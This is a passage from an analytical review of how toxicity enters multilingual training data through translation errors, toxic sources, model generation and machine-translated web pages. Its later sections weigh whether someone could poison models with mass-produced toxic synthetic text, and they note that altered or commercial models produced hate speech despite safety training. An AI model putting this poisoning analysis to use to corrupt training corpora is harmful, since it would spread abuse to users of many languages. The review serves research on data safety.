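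The researchers noticed that sentences with quotation marks, web addresses, online usernames or words in capitals, which are all common on web pages, often led to hallucinations. Between 60% and 80% of the hallucinations were repetitive loops, which a program can find by counting repeated phrases. The rest are harder to find. These figures cover hallucinations of every kind, so they don't show how many were toxic. Holwerda (2026), in *Twitter’s “AI” translate feature is deep into hardcore pornography*, relays anecdotal reports of obscene ones, in which the Grok model turned tame posts on the social network X into pornographic text.

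### Do low-resource languages fare worst?

The results in Costa-jussà and colleagues' paper only weakly support their claim that the languages with the most added toxicity tend to be low-resource. Of the six languages above 2%, four are low-resource under the NLLB definition and two, Indonesian and Tswana, are high-resource. Most of the languages NLLB covers are low-resource, so a random six would also include about four low-resource languages on average.

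They also did not find a link between added toxicity and translation quality. They compared each language's rate of added toxicity with its score on chrF, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one, character by character. The correlation was −0.06, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 means that toxicity falls in a perfect straight line as quality rises. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.23 to +0.12, so a strong relationship is unlikely.

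This comparison is limited in two ways. The quality scores came from FLORES-200, and a system that translates encyclopaedia sentences well may still fail to translate "lesbian grandmother" politely. The word lists also differ in how much toxicity they catch. If a language has both poor translations and a short list, much of its added toxicity will go uncounted, which would hide a real relationship between translation quality and added toxicity.

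For hallucinations, by contrast, the amount of training data clearly matters. Guerreiro and colleagues found these rates in translation to and from English:

| Model | Parameters | Low-resource, mean | Low-resource, median | High-resource, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMaLL100 | 330 million | 2.35% | 0.57% | 0.005% |
| M2M-100, small | 418 million | 15.20% | 2.86% | 0.025% |
| M2M-100, medium | 1.2 billion | 12.53% | 1.42% | 0.010% |
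| M2M-100, large | 12 billion | 11.22% | 2.19% | 0.000% |

The means for low-resource languages are far higher than the medians because a few translation directions went very badly. SMaLL100 did much better than related models, despite being the smallest. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest this is partly because its training gave every language pair equal weight and partly because its design makes it rely more on the source.

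These findings are compatible with those of Costa-jussà and colleagues. A system can translate "queer" with an offensive word even in a language it otherwise translates well, as happened in Spanish. Hallucination, where the output is unrelated to the source, is mainly a problem in languages with little training data. Scarce data therefore seems to increase the risk of hallucinated toxicity in particular, while mistranslated descriptions of people can occur in almost any language. This explanation is tentative because the two studies used different translation systems.

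### What newer systems add

Alastruey and colleagues tested four systems in March 2026 with OmniTOX, their classifier based on sentence embeddings. They used BOUQuET, a collection of non-toxic sentences that professionals wrote and translated. It covered 207 languages at the time.

OmniTOX gives each sentence a raw score $z$, and it tends to give higher scores in some languages than in others. To correct for this, Alastruey and colleagues subtracted $\mu$, the average score of the BOUQuET sentences in the same language. They then defined added toxicity as the difference between the corrected scores of the translation and the source:

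$$\Delta = (z_{\text{translation}} - \mu_{\text{translation}}) - (z_{\text{source}} - \mu_{\text{source}})$$

They flagged a translation if it met two conditions. $\Delta$ had to exceed a threshold, set for each translation direction so that about 5% of clean sentence pairs would exceed it. OmniTOX also had to put the probability that the translation was toxic above 20%, which was meant to exclude trivial changes between two harmless sentences. These are the shares of translations they flagged:

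| System | Into English | Out of English |
|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 (3 billion parameters) | 1.10% | 0.07% |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) | 0.25% | 0.06% |
| OMT-NLLB | 0.69% | 0.04% |
| OMT-LLaMA | 0.52% | 0.06% |

The last two are the new systems. OMT-NLLB has a similar design to NLLB-200, and OMT-LLaMA is a general language model adapted for translation. Alastruey and colleagues conclude that none of the four adds a meaningful amount of toxicity. The first condition alone would flag 5% of clean pairs, and all the rates are well below that, so every flag could have been a false alarm.

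The differences between systems translating into English probably reflect the translations, because the source sentences, detector and thresholds were the same for all four. NLLB-200 had over four times as many flags as Gemma 3. For languages that NLLB-200 does not support, the researchers had to label the text as the most similar supported language, which may have led to some strange output. The evaluation was automatic, so the flagged sentences may not actually have been offensive.

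The difference between directions looks more like an effect of the detector. All four systems had at least four times as many flags into English as out of it. But the second condition uses the uncorrected score, so it is harder to meet in languages where OmniTOX generally gives low scores. Suppose the source sentence has exactly the average score for its language, and the threshold for $\Delta$ is 1.5:

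| | Usual score in the language | Score of this translation | $\Delta$ | Probability of toxicity | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | −3 | −1 | 2 | 27% | Yes |
| Language B | −6 | −3 | 3 | 5% | No |

The translation into language B has the larger increase in score, but only the translation into language A is flagged. These scores are invented, and Alastruey and colleagues do not say how much this problem affected their results. OmniTOX may be better at recognising toxicity in English than in other languages. Most of its training examples were in other languages, but English had more than any other single language, and the researchers could test the classifier in only 30 languages.

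The average values of $\Delta$ also suggest that it reflects something besides toxicity. For NLLB-200, the average was 0.19 for translation into English and −0.20 for translation out of English. A negative value should mean that the translations were less toxic than their sources, but these sources contained no toxicity. Perhaps the system's translations were blander than the human ones, or less fluent in a way that lowered the score.

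Word lists gave the opposite result for translation direction. *SeamlessM4T* (2023) reports that when Meta's speech and text translation system translated recorded speech into text, an average of 0.11% of translations into English had added toxicity, compared with 0.21% of those out of English. Guerreiro and colleagues also found toxic hallucinations mainly in translations out of English. Word lists also produce false alarms, so these results don't prove that OmniTOX is wrong. But Alastruey and colleagues themselves describe translation into low-resource languages as the harder task, so it would be surprising if it really added less toxicity.

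They also acknowledge that BOUQuET may not be a demanding enough test, since its sentences are unlikely to lead a system to produce an insult. One alternative is the dataset in *Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias* (Tan, Hansanti and colleagues, 2024), which extends HolisticBias to about 6 million sentences in eight languages. Human translators translated the templates, nouns and descriptions separately, and a program combined them. Up to 2.3% of translations of these sentences contained added toxicity.

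Translation out of English matters most for synthetic pretraining data. To check whether rates such as 0.06% are accurate, native speakers would have to read a sample of the translations that OmniTOX did not flag, especially in languages other than the 30 in which Alastruey and colleagues tested it.

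## How do source documents, text-generating models and recycled web pages bring toxicity in?

Even a perfect translation system would produce toxic training text from toxic source documents. A language model can also write abusive text without translating anything, and a crawler can pick up bad machine translations that other people have published.

### Toxic source text

The NLLB team looked for toxic text in the sentence pairs used to train their translation system. They counted sentences that contained at least one entry from their word lists, whether or not the translation also contained one. They could use the same list for the English side of every corpus. In other languages, a high count may only mean that the list includes a word with a common innocent use.

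To correct for this, the team subtracted the rate they found in the Christian Bible, which exists in many languages and should be about equally toxic in all of them. Suppose the list for one language flags 3% of Bible verses and 4% of film subtitles, while the list for another flags 0.5% and 1.5%. The subtitle rates differ by a factor of nearly three, but after the subtraction both are 1%.

This correction is rough. If an insult on the list is also the ordinary word for a donkey, it will cause many false alarms in the Bible and few in film subtitles, so the subtraction will make the subtitles look cleaner than they are. The correction also can't make up for insults missing from the list. The team left the rate uncorrected for languages in which they had no Bible text.

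The rates varied by language and corpus. In several languages, they were higher in OpenSubtitles, a collection of film and television subtitles, and QED, a collection of subtitles for educational videos, than in the sentence pairs the team had mined from the web. *No Language Left Behind* plots the percentages without listing them, so these comparisons are more useful than estimates of the exact rates.

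Swearing is expected in films, but the result for QED suggests that educational material sometimes contains toxic text too. When the team examined a sample of the flagged text, they found that much of it came from mismatched pairs in which only one side was toxic. The other side usually omitted the toxic part and sometimes toned it down. The counts therefore show that these corpora contain toxic text, but they are a poor guide to how often translations preserve it. A developer who machine-translated the toxic side would have no human subtitler to soften it.

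Some of the flagged text may also be harmless. The NLLB paper's example of correctly translated toxicity is a German sentence telling people not to joke about the Holocaust or the Nazis.

In *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) give better evidence that toxicity survives translation. They needed toxic documents in 17 languages and found too few in nine of them, so they used an NLLB system to translate toxic documents from elsewhere. They scored the originals and the translations with Perspective API, a widely used program that rates a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.725, so more toxic originals generally had more toxic translations. The correlation doesn't show whether the translations were milder overall, because it would be the same if every translation scored 0.2 lower than its original.

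Jain and colleagues searched for toxic documents in mC4, one of the web collections that Doshi and colleagues merged into their corpus. The compilers of mC4 had already removed pages that contained words from a list. Out of 5 million samples, Jain and colleagues found a toxicity rate below 0.01% in nine languages, including Arabic, French and Indonesian. Hindi was not one of the nine, and they found higher rates in the other languages.

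Translation multiplies whatever toxic text the filters miss. Idahl and colleagues translated English documents into 36 languages, so one abusive page could become 36. Removing duplicates within each language would not remove these translations, because each is in a different language.

### Toxic text from a generating model

Jain and colleagues collected these documents to test how readily language models write toxic text. They defined toxicity as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that would probably drive people out of a discussion. This definition is broader than those used by Meta's researchers. They covered the 17 languages that Perspective could score. Six were Hindi, Arabic, Indonesian, Korean, Japanese and Chinese, and the other eleven were European languages such as English, Czech and Swedish.

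For each language, they took 6,250 documents from each quarter of the toxicity scale and cut every document in half. The first half became a prompt, about 400 tokens long on average, for a model to continue. The full dataset has 425,000 prompts. To test 62 models, the researchers used 5,000 prompts per language and had each model write ten continuations of each. A model's average toxicity is

$$AT = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} t(c_{p,i})$$

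where $P$ is the set of prompts, $c_{p,i}$ is the model's $i$-th continuation of prompt $p$, and $t$ is the Perspective score. If nine continuations of a prompt score 0.1 and one scores 0.9, the average for that prompt is 0.18. An average of 0.2 therefore doesn't mean that a fifth of the text is toxic. The researchers also counted the prompts for which at least one of the ten continuations scored 0.5 or more.

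They divided the languages into three groups by how much data each has. These are the results for four of the six multilingual models they compared in this way:

| Model | Average toxicity, high-resource | Medium | Low | Prompts with a toxic continuation, high-resource | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ, 560 million parameters | 0.142 | 0.157 | 0.163 | 27.2% | 31.1% |
| BLOOMZ, 7.1 billion parameters | 0.182 | 0.169 | 0.222 | 34.2% | 41.6% |
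| Aya 101 | 0.179 | 0.203 | 0.212 | 34.0% | 39.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.197 | 0.207 | 0.216 | 26.4% | 27.1% |

All six models had their highest average toxicity in the low-resource group, but the pattern is not very regular. Three of the four BLOOMZ models scored lower in the medium-resource group than in the high-resource one, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was only about 10% more toxic in the low-resource group than in the high-resource one. A difference that small could come from Perspective, which Jain and colleagues acknowledge is biased in some languages, such as German.

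"Low-resource" is also a relative term here. Jain and colleagues could not include languages with very little text because there were no tools to score toxicity in them. Their results make it plausible that models would write more toxic text in Wolof or Maltese, but they did not test this.

The evidence on model size is mixed. Jain and colleagues tested how toxicity varies with size in English using Pythia, a family of models of different sizes trained on the same data. Toxicity rose with size up to about 2.8 billion parameters and then levelled off. They suggest that toxic language is rare enough in the training data that only a fairly large model learns to reproduce it. Across all the models that had only been pretrained, however, the correlation between size and toxicity was 0.015. Among models with further training to make them safer, one family became slightly less toxic and then more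 toxic as size increased, while another did the opposite.

Training after pretraining affected a model's toxicity more than its size did. Models with pretraining alone had an average toxicity of 0.281, significantly higher than models that developers had also trained to follow instructions or to match people's preferences. The lowest score, 0.078, came from a chat version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. This is somewhat reassuring, because developers who want a model to write textbook chapters will normally choose one that follows instructions.

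These scores can't easily be converted into an error rate for text written in response to textbook-style instructions. Half the documents used to make the prompts were in the upper half of the toxicity scale, and models tend to continue in the tone they are given. The correlation between prompt toxicity and continuation toxicity was 0.65 for models with only pretraining and 0.49 across all models. A textbook-style instruction, such as a request for a chapter on photosynthesis, contains no abuse to continue. When Jain and colleagues prompted multilingual models with translated requests from real chatbot users, the output was less toxic than with their own prompts, so their scores probably overstate the risk from ordinary instructions.

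In the tests, models continued some harmless prompts with toxic text, so they can produce it even when nothing toxic precedes it. The risk is probably greater when a developer gives the model a web page to rewrite, because that is closer to what Jain and colleagues tested. Assigning the model a persona, as BhashaKritika did for some documents, may also increase the risk. Dan and colleagues cite 2023 research in which personas made models' output more toxic.

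Later datasets don't settle the question either. Dan and colleagues describe RTP-LX, which has over a thousand prompts in each of 28 languages. People adapted the prompts to each culture, and native speakers labelled insults as well as subtler harms such as microaggressions. Another dataset, TET, takes 2,546 prompts from a million real conversations with language models, but they are all in English and were chosen to expose hidden toxic behaviour. To find the toxicity rate in textbook-style synthetic data, researchers would have to sample the generated text itself. They would also need to repeat the measurement for current models, since the models in Jain and colleagues' study date from 2024 or earlier.

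### Machine translations already on the web

A developer who avoids synthetic data may still collect some by accident. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) studied 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages. They took sentence pairs that other researchers had extracted from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and joined pairs that shared a sentence. If "hello" is paired with "hola" in Spanish and with "olá" in Portuguese, the three sentences form one group.

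They found that 57.1% of the sentences that had a translation belonged to groups covering three or more languages. Only 9.4% of the English sentences in the archive and 17.5% of the French ones had a translation, and some of those were originals rather than translations themselves.

Thompson and colleagues inferred which text was machine-translated from its quality, rather than identifying it directly. An automatic scoring program rated quality at 74.5 on average for sentences that appeared in only two languages and 68.3 for those in eight or more. Few people would pay human translators to put the same poor text into eight languages, so the inference seems sound. Sentences in languages with less text also tended to appear in more languages, with an average of 8.6 for the ten languages with the least text and 4.0 for the ten with the most.

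Thompson and colleagues conclude from this that machine translation makes up a large fraction of all web text in lower-resource languages. This conclusion is less certain than the 57.1% figure, because they could calculate the share of sentences with a translation for only the 54 largest languages. The web pages they studied also date from December 2017 to February 2020, before chatbots made it easy to produce text in bulk.

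If they are right, some of the web text that Doshi and colleagues call "clean" is probably machine-translated too. It would have no identifier linking it to an original, so an auditor who found an insult in it could not easily tell whether a person or a program wrote it.

Small editions of Wikipedia have the same problem, and they matter because Wikipedia and the Bible supply most of FineWeb2's text in many languages. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025) describes how Kenneth Wehr took over the Greenlandic edition and first deleted almost everything. The Wikimedia Language Committee has since accepted a proposal to close the edition. According to Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed over two decades, most articles were short or unintelligible, and machine translation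 had "frequently produced nonsense".

Larger Wikipedia editions have also had trouble. In *“AI” translations are ruining Wikipedia* (2026), Holwerda relays a 404 Media report that editors restricted some paid contributors after finding that their AI translations had added errors to articles.

This is not direct evidence of toxicity, because Thompson and colleagues did not measure it and nonsensical text in Greenlandic is not necessarily abusive. The most widely translated content seems fairly bland. When linguists sorted 10,000 English sentences by topic, conversation and opinion accounted for 22.5% of those that appeared in two languages and 40.1% of those in eight or more. Thompson and colleagues looked up a sample of the latter and found that most came from low-quality articles on subjects such as deciding to be happy or tips for new boat owners, probably written to earn advertising money.

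Still, some toxic text probably gets in this way, because people who publish machine translations in bulk also publish the errors. At the rate of about 0.06% that Costa-jussà and colleagues found in formal text, a small Wikipedia with 10,000 machine-translated sentences would contain about six with added toxicity. Older translation systems may have done worse, particularly on opinion articles, which are likely to say more about people. A new translation system trained on these pages could repeat their mistakes.

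Thompson and colleagues suggest filtering out sentences that appear in many languages, or using programs that detect machine translation. Simpler rules may also help. The makers of another web collection told them that removing text from common translation plug-ins eliminated most of its sentence pairs in low-resource languages.

### Artificial data with no natural text

If the toxicity comes from natural text, one option is to use less of it. He, Blackwood and colleagues (2022) compared three ways to do this for translation systems in *Synthetic Pre-Training Tasks for Neural Machine Translation*. They trained each system first on 2 million artificial sentence pairs, then on a smaller number of real ones.

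The "obfuscation" data consists of real German and English sentence pairs with words replaced by nonsense, always the same nonsense for the same word. The "phrases" data consists of matching phrases cut out of real translations and joined at random. The "trees" data was made without any natural text, by a program that generated strings of meaningless three-letter words, split each string repeatedly into smaller parts, and swapped some of the parts to make the "translation". From "abc def ghi", for example, it might produce "GHI ABC DEF". A system trained on this can learn that translation changes the order of groups of words, but it can't learn any insults.

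He and colleagues then translated a test set and 100,000 other sentences, and used the NLLB word lists to count translations with added toxicity. The table gives this toxicity rate, presumably as a percentage, followed by the BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Translation | No pretraining | M2M-100 | Obfuscation | Phrases | Trees |
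|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to Indonesian | 0.68 / 6.6 | 0.68 / 32.9 | 0.34 / 18.2 | 0.50 / 14.7 | 0.45 / 11.7 |
| German to Burmese | 0.01 / 15.2 | 0.03 / 9.1 | 0.01 / 22.4 | 0.02 / 19.6 | 0.01 / 12.3 |
| Indonesian to English | 0.05 / 18.2 | 0.28 / 30.2 | 0.11 / 29.0 | 0.10 / 27.3 | 0.10 / 23.1 |
| Burmese to English | 0.02 / 4.1 | 0.15 / 1.8 | 0.08 / 16.4 | 0.02 / 14.0 | 0.01 / 11.4 |
| Burmese to Tagalog | 0.04 / 16.4 | 0.06 / 14.2 | 0.04 / 23.6 | 0.03 / 22.5 | 0.02 / 20.7 |

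He and colleagues conclude that the trees gave the lowest toxicity of their three methods. The trees had the lowest rate, or tied for it, in four of the five rows. Obfuscation did better in German to Indonesian, and the rates in that row are high enough to make the two methods' averages almost equal, at 0.116 for obfuscation and 0.118 for trees. Some of the other differences are tiny. A gap of 0.01 percentage points is about ten sentences in 100,000.

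The three methods differ more clearly from M2M-100, which learned from real web text. All three had lower toxicity than M2M-100 in every row, and the average rate with the trees was about half that of M2M-100. They could not remove toxicity completely, because the systems later learned from real sentence pairs. In German to Indonesian, the system with no pretraining was as toxic as M2M-100, so artificial pretraining could not have solved the whole problem there.

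But translation was worse with the trees, which had the lowest BLEU score of the three methods in every row, 2.9 to 10.1 points below obfuscation. They still helped when real data was scarce, raising the Burmese-to-English score from 4.1 to 11.4. With over 200,000 real sentence pairs, as in Turkish to English, they didn't help.

A general language model would lose much more from pretraining on strings like "abc def ghi". The translation systems could learn their vocabulary from the real pairs afterwards, but a language model has to learn words, facts and style from its pretraining corpus, and these strings contain none of them.

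## Could someone use synthetic data to make a model toxic in many languages?

Doshi and colleagues warn about mass-produced toxic data. For that warning to hold, someone must be able to produce varied toxic text in many languages, the text must get into a model's training data, and the model must then write toxic text itself. Researchers have tested parts of this sequence, mostly in English, but extending their results to many languages is still largely an inference.

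### Can machines write varied toxic text?

Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, tested whether language models could write toxic sentences to train detoxification models. These models rewrite abusive sentences politely without changing their meaning, and they learn from pairs of sentences, one toxic and one neutral.

They gave five open models two kinds of English sentence to make toxic: the neutral halves of ParaDetox, a set of pairs made by people, and negative film reviews. They then trained a detoxification model on each resulting set and tested it on ParaDetox sentences. The joint score runs from 0 to 1 and combines politeness, preserved meaning and fluency:

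| Who wrote the toxic training text | Joint score | Different insults in the training data | Different insults left after detoxification |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.481 | 390 | 34 |
| Models, from neutral ParaDetox sentences | 0.428–0.459 | 293–367 | 36–45 |
| Models, from negative reviews | 0.322–0.362 | 326–386 | 40–49 |

The models trained on machine-written text scored 5% to 11% lower when the source was ParaDetox, and 25% to 33% lower when it was reviews. Pletenev and colleagues attribute the lower scores to repetition. The largest Qwen3 model they tried used one swear word 15,413 times, more than four times as often as its second most common. In the human text, the most common swear word was less than twice as frequent as the second.

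The table only partly supports this explanation. The text made from reviews contained at least as wide a range of insults as the text made from ParaDetox, yet it produced much worse detoxification models. The researchers attribute most of that drop to changes in meaning, because adding abuse to an already negative sentence often distorts it. Repetition may still explain the smaller losses.

Someone who wanted to make a model toxic would also have a lower standard to meet. A detoxification model has to recognise the many ways people insult each other, and its training pairs must match in meaning. Neither is necessary for a toxic model, since one that used the same swear word in every paragraph would still be toxic. The study therefore doesn't show that machine-written abuse would fail to make a model toxic, though it suggests that such text might be fairly easy to find, since a short word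 list would catch much of it.

Safety training makes toxic text harder to produce but doesn't reliably prevent it. *ToxiGAN* (Li, Fillies and Paschke, 2026), a study of artificial examples for training hate-speech classifiers, reports that safety-trained models asked for toxic text tend to give sanitised or generic answers. However, Pletenev and colleagues used altered models that did not refuse, and *ToxSyn-PT* (Brito, Dollis and colleagues, 2026) obtained thousands of hateful Portuguese sentences from OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o Mini.

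They also had a defensive purpose. Existing Portuguese hate-speech datasets had few examples aimed at particular minorities and did not label harmless sentences about the same groups. A classifier trained on such data may learn to treat any mention of Muslims, for instance, as hateful. The researchers wrote 160 sentences about Black people and women, half of them toxic, and used the model to expand these into a collection covering nine groups. It has 24,778 toxic sentences, 25,284 harmless ones about the same groups, and 3,212 that mention none of them.

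Three native speakers labelled a test set of 5,208 sentences without seeing the intended labels. Their judgements changed about 6% of the toxicity labels and less than 1% of the target-group labels, so the model usually wrote the Portuguese text that the researchers had asked for. But a great deal of text exists in Portuguese, so this is weak evidence of how well the method would work in Wolof or Maltese.

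Brito and colleagues then trained the same classifier on ToxSyn-PT and on three collections of real social media comments. They tested each version on several datasets, including a machine translation of ToxiGen, an English collection of sentences about minorities. These are the shares of toxic sentences that each version caught:

| Training data | ToxSyn-PT | ToxiGen, translated | ToLD-BR (tweets) |
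|---|---|---|---|
| ToxSyn-PT | 94% | 77% | 17% |
| ToLD-BR | 0% | 9% | 78% |
| HateBR | 18% | 17% | 78% |
| OLID-BR | 20% | 19% | 95% |

The classifier trained on tweets caught 10 of 2,472 toxic sentences, which rounds to 0%. Brito and colleagues conclude that social media abuse, which is often explicit and impulsive, is a different problem from hatred of minorities, which is often implied. This is plausible, but ToxiGen, like ToxSyn-PT, consists of machine-written sentences. The classifier trained on ToxSyn-PT may have done well on both datasets because it had learned to recognize the style of machine-written text. Either way, a developer should not assume that a detector trained on real tweets will find machine-written hate speech.

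Translation is the other way to get toxic text in many languages. Jain and colleagues found that toxic documents tend to remain toxic after machine translation. But the translations may not sound native. Brito and colleagues found that the translated ToxiGen contained awkward phrases and slurs that did not suit Brazilian culture.

Someone could therefore probably produce a lot of toxic text in languages that current systems handle well. The text is much less certain to be varied and idiomatic, especially in low-resource languages. Pletenev and colleagues tested only English, and Brito and colleagues only Portuguese.

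### How could toxic text get into training data?

A developer who wants a toxic model can include toxic synthetic text in its training data. An outsider who wants to corrupt other people's models has a harder task, because they must publish the text and hope developers collect it. Researchers who work on data poisoning study how planted training examples can change a model's behaviour.

Web crawlers collect toxic text. *Towards Safer Pretraining*, a study of harmful content in web datasets, reports that Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb often contain hate speech. C4 is a widely used English dataset drawn from Common Crawl. Presumably people wrote most of the abuse for other people to read, not to influence a model.

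Planted text would also have to survive filtering and make up enough of the corpus to matter. This would be difficult in English, where even 1% of FineWeb would be 150 billion tokens. But most of the languages in FineWeb2 have so few documents that a few hundred abusive pages could be several per cent of the text. People who build corpora for these languages have good reason to check where each document came from.

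Neither Pletenev and colleagues nor Brito and colleagues describe a real case of someone making toxic data in several languages to corrupt a model. Both warn of misuse, and Brito and colleagues specifically mention training language models to produce hate speech. But neither group was investigating such cases, so the lack of examples in their papers is not evidence that it hasn't happened.

Toxic text can go unnoticed in a corpus that many researchers use. The BabyLM Challenge is an annual competition to train language models on no more than 100 million words, roughly what a child has encountered by age 13. The organisers provide an English corpus that includes speech addressed to children, children's stories, film subtitles and Simple English Wikipedia.

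In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) used automatic classifiers, which labelled 3.12% of sentences in the 2023 BabyLM corpus as toxic and 0.55% as hate speech. In a reconstruction of the Wikipedia and book text used to train BERT, a language model from 2018, the figures were 0.95% and 0.34%. Some of the labels may be wrong, but the researchers found blatantly racist and sexualised terms in the BabyLM corpus. Nobody had to plant these terms, because they were already in sources the organisers had chosen for seeming suitable for children.

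### Does toxic training text make a model toxic?

Models trained on the BabyLM corpus produced toxic text and hate speech, according to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), the call for entries to the 2026 competition. This caused problems in the 2025 competition, where some of the models had to converse with a larger "teacher" model. In response, the organisers released a detoxified corpus for 2026, following Trhlik and colleagues' procedure.

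The episode suggests that the toxic sentences were the cause, but showing this requires comparing models. Trhlik and colleagues did so, but they measured bias, not toxic output. Their tests count how often a model prefers a stereotypical sentence to one that contradicts the stereotype, so an unbiased model would score 50%.

They trained one model on the original corpus and another on the same corpus with all the toxic sentences deleted. Deleting them reduced bias significantly and made the model slightly worse at language tasks. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences instead hurt performance by a similar amount but did not reduce bias as much, so the toxic sentences themselves seem to have contributed to the bias.

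The researchers also had Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion parameters, rewrite the toxic sentences politely. This improved performance slightly but reduced bias surprisingly little. They suggest that the rewriting may have introduced the larger model's own style and biases.

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues studied 28 English models with 1.5 billion parameters each. They removed documents from C4 that scored above various toxicity thresholds on Perspective, then trained models on what was left. The output of models trained on heavily filtered text was the least toxic, but these models were also the worst at recognising toxic text, even after further training on labelled examples.

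Filtering also affected the models' ability to answer questions that had nothing to do with toxicity:

| Documents removed from C4 | Share of corpus kept | Average change in question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
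| Toxicity below 0.06 | 92% | +1.7% |

Longpre and colleagues say that the losses may simply come from having less text. This can't explain the last row, where removing the least toxic 8% of the corpus raised the score. But the smallest differences may be due to chance, because the researchers trained each model only once. The strictest filter removed 39% of C4, most of which was almost certainly not abuse. Such broad filtering can also remove text by and about minorities.

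When Longpre and colleagues filtered training data for quality, removing documents that looked unlike Wikipedia, books and other sources they considered good, the resulting models answered questions better but wrote more toxic text. Books are a possible reason, since they are well written but often contain swearing and sex. When the researchers removed books from another corpus, the Pile, toxicity fell by about 6% on average across three measures, although books made up only 7% of the text. But removing the highest-quality documents from C4 also increased toxicity, so high-quality text does not always make models more toxic. Developers who use a quality filter to reduce toxicity may increase it instead.

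### The argument for keeping some toxic text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that developers should judge a corpus by how the model behaves after all its training, including any later attempt to make it less toxic. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open English model with a billion parameters, on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points.

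They then had the models continue prompts from two English collections, ToxiGen and *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), and scored the results with Perspective. The table gives toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100, with the ToxiGen score first:

| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 31.2 | 49.5 / 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 / 31.0 | 29.1 / 24.8 |
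| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 / 28.0 | 37.6 / 25.8 |
| Preference tuning | 38.9 / 29.7 | 27.5 / 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 24.8 | 16.3 / 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 13.3 | 2.6 / 7.1 |

The first row is the most direct evidence that toxic text makes a model toxic, because the two models were trained on the same clean text and differed only in the 4chan posts. The other rows support the researchers' argument, because under every treatment the model trained on 4chan posts ended up less toxic than the one trained without them.

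Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further on examples of good answers. Preference tuning trains it on pairs of answers, making the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. Steering pushes the numbers inside the model away from a direction associated with toxicity while the model is writing.

The researchers' explanation is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. They measure the overlap, or entanglement, of concept $i$ as

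$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where each $v$ is a direction of length one. If the result is 0, steering can suppress the concept without affecting any other. If it is close to 1, suppressing toxicity also disrupts something else, perhaps the ability to discuss medicine. In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, the entanglement of a rare kind of sequence fell as the researchers added more examples of it.

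The evidence from Olmo itself is weaker. The researchers trained simple classifiers to recognise toxic text from the activity of each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that combine information from different words. On average, they were only about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained on 25% 4chan data than in the one trained on none. The researchers point out that steering uses only the 30 best heads, and that the 4chan model had more heads whose classifiers were very accurate.

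Strong steering also made both models worse at predicting ordinary text, particularly the one trained on 4chan. Weak steering did little such harm, so its results support their approach better. Their results were best with about 10% 4chan data. With more 4chan data, the steered models became more toxic again, though they remained less toxic than the steered model trained on C4 alone.

This is good evidence that the cleanest corpus doesn't always produce the safest model. It is less reassuring about sabotage, because the benefit depends on someone detoxifying the model afterwards, which a malicious developer would not do. The study also used human-written English and tested no dose between 0% and 5%, so it doesn't show what a small amount of machine-translated abuse would do.

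### Does toxicity carry over between languages?

The available experiments test whether making a model less toxic in one language also makes it less toxic in others. They don't test whether a model that learns insults in Hindi, for example, also becomes more abusive in Swedish.

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, tuned several multilingual models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a harmless continuation. They then had each model write 25 short continuations of toxic prompts in 17 languages. These are the shares of prompts for which at least one continuation was toxic:

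| Model | Parameters | Before | After English tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT | 1.3 billion | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM | 1.7 billion | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM | 7.1 billion | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya 23 | 8 billion | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The larger models improved less, probably because the researchers adjusted less than 2% of these models' parameters, compared with all the parameters in the two smallest models. In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech.

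To explain why English examples helped elsewhere, the researchers looked at the layers that process each token separately. The output of such a layer is a sum over its neurons:

$$\text{output} = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

Here $a_j$ is how strongly neuron $j$ responds to the text so far, and $v_j$ is what it adds to the model's representation, making some words more likely to come next. Some neurons responded to toxic prompts in different languages and made toxic words more likely in several languages. Tuning in English lowered these neurons' response, so it reduced toxicity in the other languages too.

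This makes it plausible that toxic training text in one language could make a model more abusive in others, by strengthening neurons the languages share. But Li, Yong and Bach tested how to suppress toxicity a model already had. They did not test how toxicity spreads when a model first learns it.

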